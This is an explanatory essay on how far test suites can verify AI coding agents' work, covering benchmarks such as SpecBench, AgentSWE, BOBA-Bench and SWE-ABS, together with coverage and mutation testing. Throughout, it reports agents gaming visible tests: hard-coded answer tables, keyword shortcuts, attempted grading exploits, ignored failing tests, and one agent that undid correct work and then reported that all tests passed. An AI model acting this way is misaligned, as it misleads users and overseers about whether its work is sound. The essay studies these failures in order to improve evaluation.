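He also found that the compiler contains code for a standard optimisation, removing repeated calculations, but doesn't appear to perform it. Ordinary tests that check a program's output wouldn't detect this, because the output is the same with or without the optimisation.

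The compiler also mishandled some valid programs. The computer scientist Regehr lists repairs to several such faults. In one, the compiler shortened comparisons between numbers too aggressively and could treat a negative number as a large positive one. Lattner (2026), who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the source code in *The Claude C Compiler*. He considers the project a milestone for AI, but thinks several design choices look like attempts to pass tests, where a human would have built something more general. He doubts that the compiler will work well far beyond its test suite.

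### Faster code that did not speed up the real work

Before *SpecBench*, the same team studied agents that try to make existing code faster or better. The visible measure was a score rather than a list of passes and failures. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and each run lasted 100 steps.

One set of 43 tasks came from KernelBench. The agents had to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy calculations in machine learning on graphics chips. They could see how fast each kernel ran on its own, but the hidden measure was how fast an entire model trained with the new kernel. The other set had ten tasks from ALE-Bench, on problems such as scheduling and packing. The agents saw their scores on some examples, and the researchers judged the result on the full hidden set.

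The researchers counted an attempt as reward hacking if it improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. This happened in 73.8% of KernelBench attempts and 46.8% of ALE-Bench attempts. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Most of the real improvements seem to have come in the early steps, with later steps mostly raising the visible score.

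Some agents exploited the measure, for instance by tuning a kernel to a narrow set of data shapes. But a real speedup to a kernel can also make no measurable difference to training. If the kernel accounts for 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5%, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. The study would count this as reward hacking, so its KernelBench rate probably overstates how often agents exploited the score.

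The team also asked the model to review its own history for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. When it did so after every visible improvement, the rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. The researchers have no firm explanation for the difference.

### Agents that build other agents

Models have improved since those experiments. In a more recent one, *AgentSWE* (October 2026), Wang, Qian and colleagues asked coding agents to build other agents from a written description, as a customer without programming skills might. The ten tasks of this kind included translating scientific PDFs and turning documents into editable slides. For each task, the builder could test its work on two example cases. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six held-out cases, which also covered requirements that were in the description but not in the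 examples. A language model graded each result from 0 to 100.

Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each attempted all ten tasks. Eleven of the 50 runs ended development with a score of at least 90 on the example cases. The agents from those 11 runs averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

Only one of the 11 had the answers to its two examples written into the code. The rest failed in more ordinary ways. Across all the runs the researchers traced, 58% of the held-out executions produced no valid result, usually because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time. These failures were hard to predict from the source code. A language model that reviewed the code without running it rated the programs that scored zero almost as highly as the others (44.2 points against 45.8).

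Builders also received more direct hints than a failed test usually gives. In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek V4 Pro added features to an existing agent, the feedback it received on the example cases named a requirement that the finished version still violated.

A third group of tasks was more like KernelBench, in that builders started with a working agent and tried to raise its score. They raised it by 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro made the agent look for keywords in each request and follow instructions written for the kinds of task in the visible cases. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the held-out ones.

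Giving builders more examples or more time to run each case didn't close the gap. Going from no example cases to two raised the held-out score from 0 to 34 for PDF translation and from 4 to 34 for slides. Two further examples added nothing for the PDFs, and the score for slides fell to 15, though with only three runs in each condition that fall could be partly chance. In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt all ten agents with two and a half times as long to run each case. The builders averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the held-out cases.

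Most test suites contain far more than two examples, so we can't infer much from the size of this gap about projects with good tests. It is more relevant to people who can't program and judge an agent's work by trying it once or twice.

### Whether the gap measures reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". They reason that a program that follows the specification would pass both suites, so any gap shows that the agent gamed the visible tests. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A gap shows only that the program doesn't meet the specification, which can also happen because the job is too hard for the agent.

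The held-out tests are harder, which alone produces a gap. Suppose an agent never sees any tests and gets each feature right 95% of the time, independently. It will pass 95% of the tests that use one feature, but only 81% of those that need four features to work at once (0.95⁴) and 66% of those that need eight. Those are gaps of 14 and 29 points, even though the agent could not have tailored its code to the tests. Larger programs tend to have more interacting features, so the gap would also grow with size.

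The searches were also short, typically finishing in two to four hours, even though some of the reference programs are tens of thousands of lines long.

The gap is not a good measure of quality either, as the compilers and the database show.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler made of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database with separate clauses | 100% | 35% | 65 |
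| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |
| Genuine compiler that the search abandoned | 53% | 43% | 10 |

The abandoned compiler has the smallest gap, but Claude's C Compiler passed almost twice as many of the same held-out tests, so choosing between them by the gap would mean picking the worse one.

The researchers sorted the programs by what had gone wrong and found that deliberate exploits, like the table of stored answers, were rare. Isolated features and missed edge cases were much more common, especially among weaker models. The researchers say the SQL agent was not deliberately hacking. Its database still counts as reward hacking if intent doesn't matter, but then the term covers both programs built to trick their tests and unfinished programs written in good faith.

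Measuring how much of the gap comes from working towards the tests requires comparing agents that can see them with agents that can't. Ma and colleagues did this in their data table study, where only agents that ran the tests bypassed the library they were supposed to build. Having the tests also seems to have led agents to skip work that the tests didn't measure. All three Claude agents without the tests included the file needed to publish the library, but none of the six with the tests did. This is good evidence that visible tests can change what an agent builds, although Ma and colleagues don't call it reward hacking, because the tests were sound.

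In *AgentSWE*, by contrast, builders with no examples did far worse than those with two. Visible tests can therefore help an agent and mislead it at the same time. *SpecBench* has no runs without visible tests, so it can't show which effect was larger.

Agents may also attempt deliberate exploits more often than the *SpecBench* results suggest. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which gives agents many hours for each task, 15 of the 20 audited tasks had at least one run in which an agent tried to exploit the grading. None of these attempts earned a reward, because the benchmark's defences blocked them. The count is by task, so it could be high even if only a small share of runs involved an attempt. The attempts used between 5% and 45% of the computing that honest runs on the same task needed. On a long task, an agent has more time to find a shortcut and can save more work by taking it.

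Reviewing an agent's work is a better way to catch such attempts than comparing two pass rates. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily store the expected answers or edit the tests. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests added very little. The table of stored answers would be just as easy to spot, since anyone who opened the file would see that it wasn't a compiler. The fault in the SQL database would be much harder to find by reading, but a single query combining a join with a grouping would reveal it at once.

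## When the agent writes its own tests

In most of the cases so far, people wrote the tests, but in everyday work an agent often writes both the code and its tests. If the agent misunderstands the request, it will probably make the same mistake in both, so the tests will pass even though the code doesn't do what was requested.

### One misreading in two places

Suppose a shop asks for 10% off orders of £100 or more. The agent takes this to mean orders over £100 and writes:

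```python
def price(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

It then adds two tests:

```python
def test_discount():
    assert price(200) == 180

def test_no_discount_at_100():
    assert price(100) == 100
```

Both tests pass. The second checks the boundary, where an experienced tester would look first, but its expected value is wrong, because an order of exactly £100 should cost £90. The agent worked out the expected value from the same misreading that made it write `>` instead of `>=`.

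The wrong test can also do harm later. If somebody corrects the function, the test will fail, and an agent told to keep the suite passing may put the fault back.

An agent can also take the expected value from the program itself. Say it runs `price(150.25)`, sees the answer 135.225, and adds this line:

`assert price(150.25) == 135.225`

The function should have rounded the price, since nobody can pay half a penny. The test couldn't catch this mistake because it compares the function's output with a record of that same output. It can only detect whether a later edit changes the result.

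### Independent programs that failed together

An obvious remedy is to have somebody else write the tests. How much this helps depends on whether two authors make different mistakes, which software engineers have studied in *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method works best if independently written programs also fail independently.

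*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on a million more. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the programs were extremely reliable individually, but that several of them failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

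The experiment's result is narrower than people sometimes assume. In a passage that Ganssle quotes on his blog, the conclusion is limited to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson also stressed that they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. They did not show that three versions are no better than one, and they did not study tests.

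*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Combinations of five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. On the million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

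Most of the shared failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. A second agent working out the expected answers for a test suite might easily have made the same mistake.

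Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very poor version, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting works well against a fault that only one version has, but it cannot help when two of the three share the fault.

Ron and colleagues credit Eckhardt and Lee with the theoretical explanation, which is that some parts of a specification are harder than others for everyone. Suppose one agent writes the code and another writes the tests without seeing the code, and each misreads 10% of requests. If their mistakes are independent, both misread only 1% of requests, so the tests can expose 90% of the first agent's misreadings. Now suppose 80% of requests are clear and each agent has a 1% chance of misreading one, while the other 20% are ambiguous and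 the chance is 46%. Each agent still misreads 10% of requests overall, but the share that both misread rises to 4.2%. If they misread those requests in the same way, the tests will miss about 42% of the first agent's misreadings, compared with 10% if the mistakes were independent and 100% if an agent copied every misreading into its own tests.

### Twenty requests without outside feedback

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied what happens when agents have only their own checks during a long stretch of work. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests, derived from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent receives one request at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and builds on the code it left after the previous one. It can write and run tests, and it submits its work when it believes it has finished. Hidden tests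 from the project's developers then check the new feature and the earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass.

Ten agents attempted every chain eight times. On average, they completed 51% of chains, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cuadron and Gupta contrast this with much higher success rates on individual requests, but they measured the two rates differently.

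| Result | What had to pass |
|---|---|
| About 95% of single requests | One request's tests, starting from code that had passed all its earlier tests |
| 66–84% of requests in chains, depending on the model | The request's tests, plus any earlier tests that were still failing |
| 51% of chains | Every hidden test after request 20, whatever had gone wrong on the way |
| 39% of chains | Every request's tests at its first submission, without ever breaking a test that had passed |

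The 95% seems to come from runs that started from the developers' own code, where the models succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The 66% to 84% figure is lower partly because one mistake can count many times. If an agent gets request 5 wrong, never repairs it and gets everything else right, requests 5 to 20 all count as failures. Only 8.6% of the requests in the chains caused a new failure.

The drop from 95% to 51% doesn't by itself show that agents get worse when they build on their mistakes. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each request right would get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), even if no request affected another. That is close to the 39% in the last row, and Cuadron and Gupta confirm that a constant failure rate predicts each model's result on that measure to within three percentage points.

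Flawed requests or tests may also have caused some of the failures. Language models wrote the requests from the developers' tests, and a model that re-examined doubtful cases traced 795 of 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were too strict or conflicted with the request.

### Agent code and unverified code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether mistakes spread by comparing different starting points for the same request. When all the earlier work had passed the hidden tests, agents did only about one percentage point worse on average with their own code than with the developers' code. Agent-written code is therefore reasonable to build on if somebody has verified it.

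After a mistake that nobody pointed out, the models failed the next request's own tests 18 percentage points more often on average, at nearly three times the usual rate. Part of this increase arose because difficult requests tend to follow one another. To account for this, the researchers gave three of the models the same follow-up requests on the developers' code. The models failed 6% to 14% of the time on that code, compared with 22% to 29% on their own faulty code. The difference was clear for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, but for Claude Fable 5 it was small enough to be due to chance.

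Agents seldom repaired these faults by accident. Of the hidden tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% passed again later.

### What a passing run added

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran some kind of test before 97% of submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The published figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run, so a pass reduced the risk by less than one percentage point. Passing runs preceded 59% of the missed requests. These runs included the project's existing tests as well as new ones the agent wrote, so the figures cover everything the agent could check for itself.

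The agents may still have removed many faults through testing. But the final pass adds little information, as in the earlier example of an agent that repairs every failed test.

Agents also ignored some useful test failures. Cuadron and Gupta looked at 300 missed requests from earlier runs with five models. In at least 43, a test named in the agent's own output was still failing when the agent last mentioned it, and later failed in the hidden check.

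### Reviewers and an outside verdict

A second agent could review the work before anyone builds on it. In BOBA-Bench's review experiment, each of the ten models judged 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, without knowing who had written them. On average they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The GPT reviewers caught more of them but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

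Reviewers could write and run their own tests, and nearly always did, but those tests failed the wrong version of a program and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. The sample was hard because the agent that wrote each wrong program had already accepted it, and some programs may have been counted as wrong only because a hidden test was unfair. Even so, the result gives little support for replacing an outside check with another agent.

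The GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. They also accepted more of their own correct implementations. Both results would occur if a model interpreted a request the same way when writing code and when reviewing it, so they are some evidence that a reviewer repeats its own misreadings. The models might also favour code in their own style.

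Reliable outside feedback helped more. In another experiment, the agent received a message after each failed request saying that verification had failed, but not why, and had one chance to repair the work. (The abstract mentions a "single" message, but a chain could contain several.) On average, chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 for GLM-5.3. Restarting the agent on the same faulty code without the message did not help.

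The repairs also broke features that had worked. The share of chains with such a break rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because each repair began in a fresh conversation and the agent had to work out its own earlier code again.

More specific feedback worked better. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one general message, and about 46% when the message named the failing tests. Repeating the general message up to eight times raised the repair rate to between 54% and 59%, with most of the gain in the first four rounds. The feedback didn't have to be perfect. In a trial with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points.

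All these messages came from the hidden tests, which real users don't have. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that users try each feature before they ask for the next one.

### Whether writing tests raises success

If agents' own tests mostly confirm what the agents already believe, telling them to write more tests should make little difference. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined this on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. When left to decide whether to write tests, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files for only 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote test files for 97.6%. Because these are different models, the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of testing.

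The researchers therefore changed the instructions and ran four of the models again on the same 500 tasks.

| Model | New instruction | Change in tasks solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 0 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | −5 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | −13 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | −9 | −33% |

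A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word, and companies charge by the token. None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. But the margins of error are wide enough that writing no tests could have lowered Kimi K2 Thinking's success rate by as much as 6.4 percentage points, so the study doesn't prove that the tests are worthless. The agents could also run the project's existing tests and try things out on the command line. The study does show that much of the money spent on writing new test files brought little or no improvement.

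Chen and colleagues also found that all five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more print commands than assertions in their test files. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 prints and five assertions per task. Much of what looks like testing is therefore the agent observing what the program does. That can be useful, but the agent has to rely on its own reading of the request to judge whether each printed value is right.

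There is some evidence that these tests help. *REAgent* (2026), which describes a system that generates tests to guide its repairs, counts a set of tests as correct if it reproduces the reported bug and passes with the reference solution. Only 13% met this standard when a model wrote them without special guidance, and 23% to 46% did with the system's method. The paper nevertheless reports that imperfect tests can substantially improve repairs. A likely reason is that a test that reproduces a crash gives the agent information that doesn't depend on how it interprets the request.

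### Tests before code

Many programmers use *test-driven development*, in which they write a test, watch it fail, and only then write the code to make it pass. This helps people because they can't take the expected answer from code that doesn't exist yet. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a small trial of whether it helps agents too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several small programs, sometimes with instructions to use this method, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the results without knowing which were which.

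Test-driven development brought no clear improvement. On the small and medium tasks, the programs from ordinary runs usually ranked higher, and the tests from both kinds of run detected deliberate changes to the code about equally well. The test-driven runs used about 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary ones, depending on the task, although many of those were repeats of earlier text, which are cheaper. Two other runs, in which the agent wrote its tests first but didn't work through them one at a time, used fewer tokens than the ordinary runs. The trial is inconclusive because most comparisons had only two runs of each kind and the judge was an AI.

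In one test-driven run, the agent had to write a program that produced a report with totals. It added the number of employees to a sum in dollars, and one of its 34 tests confirmed the wrong total. In other runs, some tests got their expected answers by running the same code again. Writing the test first doesn't prevent such mistakes if the agent has already planned the code, because the test and the code still come from the same reading of the request. Seeing the test fail first isn't much of a safeguard either unless someone checks that it failed for the right reason.

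The author no longer tells agents to write tests first, but still wants good tests for existing features.

### Tests as a record for later work

The best argument for letting agents write tests is that the tests record how the code behaves. Even a test that copies the program's current output will fail if a later edit changes that output, and the next agent can learn from it what an earlier one meant the code to do. Most features work when an agent submits them, so most of these records will be right.

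BOBA-Bench shows how valuable such a record could be. In 44% of the chains' first failures, the agent broke something that already worked, usually a feature it had built itself a few requests earlier. In one case, GPT-5.6 was working on cleo, a library for building command-line tools. Request 8 was for three decorators (labels that a programmer puts above a function), each meant to register a command when used alone. Request 9 was for a way to combine them. Starting request 9 in a new conversation, the agent saw from the project's history that the decorators were only one change old and concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone. All 41 tests it could see for that part of the project passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed. If the agent had left behind even one test of a lone decorator after request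 8, it would have had a warning in the next conversation.

Cuadron and Gupta also tried leaving the developers' tests for completed requests in the project, where the agents could run them. For the two models with usable results, this raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points. Some of the gain may have come from the names and conventions that the tests revealed. BOBA-Bench used developers' tests and told its agents not to modify tests, so it doesn't show what would happen if agents wrote a test for each new feature and kept those tests up to date.

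Outdated tests can mislead an agent. In another project, lkml, request 2 changed how the program wrote out names, but two old tests still required a colon after a certain word. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 noticed that these tests were failing and added the colon, which undid its own correct work from request 2. It then reported that all 87 tests passed.

### When a separate test writer helps

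A separate test writer, whether a person or another agent, helps most when working from the request without seeing the code. Someone who reads the code first can easily adopt the interpretation it implements. In the shop example, a test writer who saw only the words "£100 or more" would probably expect £90 for a £100 order, and the test would fail.

But a failed test shows only that the test and the code disagree, and someone other than the agent has to decide which is right. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the requests alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of those suites. The suites may have required details that the request left open, such as the wording of an error message. A coding agent that had to satisfy tests like these would often have to break correct code, and if it could edit the tests, it could change them to match its own mistake.

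A second author also helps less with problems that everyone finds difficult in the same way, like the circle around three points. The expected answers for these problems need to come from a source that doesn't repeat the same reasoning, such as a worked example from an expert.

When a request is ambiguous, the person who made it is usually the most useful second author, because they know what they meant. The agent could list the cases where two reasonable readings give different answers and ask about those, so the person wouldn't need to write a whole suite. For the discount rule, it would need to ask only what a £100 order should cost.

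## What coverage and mutation testing reveal about a suite

Programmers have two standard ways to check a test suite, whoever wrote it. Coverage measurement records which parts of the program the tests run. Mutation testing makes small changes to the program and counts how many cause a test to fail.

### Lines, branches and paths

Suppose an online shop gives members 10% off and accepts gift vouchers, which can't take the price below zero:

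```python
def amount_due(price, voucher, member):
    if member:
        price = price * 0.9
    if voucher > price:
        voucher = price
    return price - voucher
```

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run. The body of this function has five executable lines. The call `amount_due(100, 20, False)`, for a non-member with a £20 voucher, runs the two `if` lines and the last line, so line coverage is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

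*Branch coverage* is the share of possible decision outcomes that occur during the tests. Each `if` can be true or false, so this function has four branches. In the first call both conditions are false, which covers 2 of 4, or 50%. A second call, `amount_due(100, 150, True)`, makes both conditions true and runs all five lines. On its own, that call gives 100% line coverage but 50% branch coverage. Together, the two calls give 100% of both.

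*Path coverage* is the share of complete routes through the code that the tests follow. Two decisions make four routes, and the two calls follow only two of them. Neither call has a member with a small voucher or a non-member with a large one. Full path coverage is rarely practical, because each further independent decision doubles the number of routes and a loop can add any number of them.

None of these measures depends on whether the answers are right. This test has 100% line and branch coverage:

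```python
def test_amount_due():
    amount_due(100, 20, False)
    amount_due(100, 150, True)
```

The test has no assertions, so it passes unless the function crashes. If the last line added the voucher to the price instead of subtracting it, the test would still pass. Coverage measures only the first of the four conditions for exposing a fault, which is whether a test reaches the code.

### Changing the program to test the tests

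Mutation testing also checks the other three conditions. A tool copies the program, makes one small change, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the suite on the altered copy, called a mutant. The mutant is caught if any test fails and survives if every test passes. The tool then repeats the process with a different change to the original program.

Suppose the shop's suite now checks both that the first customer pays £80 and that the second pays nothing. The table shows what six mutants return for the same two calls.

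| Change to the function | First call (should be 80) | Second call (should be 0) | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if member` becomes `if not member` | 70 | 0 | Yes |
| `price * 0.9` becomes `price / 0.9` | 80 | 0 | No |
| `voucher > price` becomes `voucher < price` | 0 | −60 | Yes |
| `voucher > price` becomes `voucher >= price` | 80 | 0 | No |
| `voucher = price` becomes `pass` (do nothing) | 80 | −60 | Yes |
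| `price - voucher` becomes `price + voucher` | 120 | 180 | Yes |

The first surviving mutant exposes a real gap in the tests. It charges members about 11% more instead of 10% less, but the only member in the tests has a voucher that covers either price. A third test, `assert amount_due(100, 20, True) == 70`, would catch it.

The other survivor is harmless. Changing `>` to `>=` matters only when the voucher equals the price, and then the extra step gives the voucher the value it already has. No test can catch this *equivalent mutant*, because it behaves exactly like the original. The mutation score therefore leaves such mutants out:

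score = mutants caught / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The mutation score here is 4 / (6 − 1), or 80%, and the third test raises it to 100%. The version without assertions scores 0% despite its full coverage.

Equivalent mutants are hard to identify. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same on every input, so somebody has to inspect the surviving mutants. This is slow and error-prone, and researchers who study large programs often assume instead that any mutant the developers' full suite misses is equivalent. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) used this rule, which labelled up to 35% of a program's mutants as equivalent. Some of those mutants probably revealed real gaps in the tests.

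### What coverage and mutation scores predict

Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether suites with higher coverage are better at catching faults. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' tests from five large Java programs, and each subset had between 3 and 3,000 tests. For each one, they measured its coverage and the share of mutants it caught.

Among subsets of equal size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was usually low to moderate, on a scale where 1 means that both measures rank the subsets in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. It was always higher when subsets of different sizes were compared together, ranging from 0.79 to 0.95. Larger subsets tend to have higher coverage and catch more mutants simply because they contain more tests. Comparing only subsets of equal size lowered the correlation from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time,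 a library that handles dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files.

Stricter kinds of coverage were no better as predictors, including one similar to what US regulators require for the most critical aircraft software. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but is a poor target.

Mutation testing judges a suite by the mutants it catches, so it matters whether mutants resemble the mistakes people make. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They compared the developers' tests with and without the test that exposes each fault. If mutants resemble real faults, the suite with that test should also catch more mutants than the suite without it, and for 73%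 of the faults it did.

Coverage was a weaker signal. Of the 480 tests that exposed these faults, 258 didn't raise line coverage, so a programmer who looked only at coverage would have seen no reason to write them. Of those 258 tests, 153 caught additional mutants.

For 95 faults, the new tests caught no additional mutants. Better rules for making mutants could have represented 32 of these. One was caused by passing values to a function in the wrong order, and another by forgetting a call that makes text safe to put on a web page. For the remaining 63, Just and colleagues found no obvious kind of small change that could have represented them.

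Even when a mutant matches a real fault, catching it hardly changes the mutation score. In the experiment, a test that exposed a fault without adding coverage caught an average of two more mutants, out of about 640 per fault. The list of surviving mutants is therefore more useful than the score.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) compared test suites of equal size for C and Java programs and found that mutation score was only weakly correlated with whether a suite caught the real fault. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults in the study. However, the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more faults than random suites of the same size.

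Several researchers from both sides, including Holmes and Just, then worked together on a reply. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that comparing random suites of equal size is the wrong approach. People write a test because something is still untested, not to reach a set number, so a suite grows partly because they are trying to cover more. Holding its size fixed removes much of the effect that the study is meant to measure.

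They also found a statistical problem in the comparison with real faults. Of the 6,068 tests available for Google's Closure Compiler, 23 expose one particular fault. A suite made of a random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. Because so few of these suites miss the fault, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only about 0.56, which people would call moderate.

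Chen and colleagues built suites one test at a time for 231 real faults. They used two methods, adding a test only if it raised coverage or only if it caught a new mutant, and compared the results with randomly chosen tests. Both methods beat random choice at the same number of tests. Until coverage was complete, choosing by coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants. Using coverage first and then mutants worked best overall, and Google does something similar.

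I find the reply convincing as a defence of coverage as a guide to the next test.

Coverage alone is still not enough to judge a test suite. When Chen and colleagues cut suites down to the fewest tests that kept full coverage, the smaller suites caught far fewer faults. When they used mutants to reduce the suites instead, most still caught the fault.

### Stricter tests for SWE-bench

*SWE-ABS*, the study that exposed the Django password fault, used both methods to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues first gave GPT-5 the request, the reference solution and the developers' tests for each task, and asked it for more tests, including tests of unusual cases. The model then checked the new tests for needlessly specific requirements and loosened them. For example, one test for the astronomy library Astropy required an error message to match a whole sentence. The revised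 test checked only that the message contained a few key words and the names of the expected and actual columns.

The researchers next looked for relevant code that the tests didn't run. They used *program slicing*, which follows variables from the lines a patch changes to find the lines that set the values those lines use, and the lines that use the values they set. If a patch changed the discount in `amount_due`, the slice would include the voucher comparison and the final subtraction, because both use `price`. A coverage tool listed the lines in the slice that no test had run, and the model wrote tests for them. To keep the slices small, the researchers followed variables only within the same function or class, so the slices could miss effects elsewhere in the program.

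The last step used subtler mutants than those in the table above. The model wrote up to two altered versions of each reference solution that looked plausible and passed the original tests but were wrong. One Astropy task was to make a file reader accept commands in any mix of upper and lower case, including "NO", which marks a missing value. The altered version accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", which no existing test tried. When a wrong version like this passed, the model wrote a test to catch it.

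Three language models voted on whether each mutant was really wrong, and their verdicts agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 sampled mutants. The check was necessary because the model that wrote the mutants sometimes failed to create a fault. In a Matplotlib task, it explained in detail how it had broken the handling of grid lines, but it had only deleted a comment. Mutants that behaved the same as the original code were still useful, because if one failed a new test, the test was too strict, and the model loosened it.

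Yu and colleagues ran the finished tests on 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents. Every patch had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

The researchers also measured the effect of each step.

| Tests in use | Tasks (of 500) with newly rejected patches | Average fall in agents' scores |
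|---|---|---|
| First set of new tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With tests for unreached code | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With tests prompted by mutants | 251 | 14.56 points |

Targeting unreached code added only eight tasks, while using mutants added another 53. But most of the effect came from the first step, in which a capable model that could see the right answer wrote more tests. Those tests may have already reached most of the relevant code, leaving little for the coverage step to add.

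Some of the new tests were unfair, like the one that enforced the 42-character limit in pytest. The researchers corrected such tests in 53 tasks before calculating the 19.78%, so that figure doesn't include their effects. If they had left out those 53 tasks instead, the new tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15% of the original total.

Even the lower figure depends on their judgement of what each task required. They sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of mistake. In a later presentation of this analysis by Yu and colleagues, 46% had faulty logic and 29% were incomplete fixes. Neither version has a category for wrongly rejected patches, so the analysis isn't an independent check on whether the rejections were fair.

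The new tests cost about $2.50 per task, so stronger tests needn't be expensive when a reference solution is available. Harder tasks didn't come with better tests. In 97 of 150 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the method exposed incorrect patches that the original tests had accepted.

### Fewer rejections from a more cautious method

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, built a similar system called STING for the same 500 tasks. It alters the reference solution using 32 fixed rules, such as reversing a condition or changing a number. It also asks a language model for variants that behave differently but are likely to pass the existing tests.

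At least one variant passed the original tests in 385 tasks (77%). The model's variants survived in 380 tasks, and the rule-based ones in only 50. The system deliberately searched for weak spots and made many attempts on each task, so the 77% figure is not the rate at which agents get tasks wrong. Some survivors may also have been equivalent to the reference solution, despite the filters meant to remove such variants.

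Li and colleagues examined a sample of 77 tasks with survivors to see what the tests had missed. In 56% of them, the tests used too few inputs. In about 20%, they didn't cover one of the routes the patch affected, and in 17% their assertions were too weak. The remaining cases depended on conditions outside the code, such as an environment variable that already had a value. Most of these gaps wouldn't appear in a coverage report, which helps explain why the coverage step in *SWE-ABS* added so little.

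STING then generates tests to catch the survivors, and keeps a test only if it meets these conditions:

- It passes on the reference solution.
- It fails on at least one variant that survived the original tests.
- It still passes when the researchers rewrite the reference solution without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another.
- A language model judges that it checks required behaviour instead of a detail of the reference solution.

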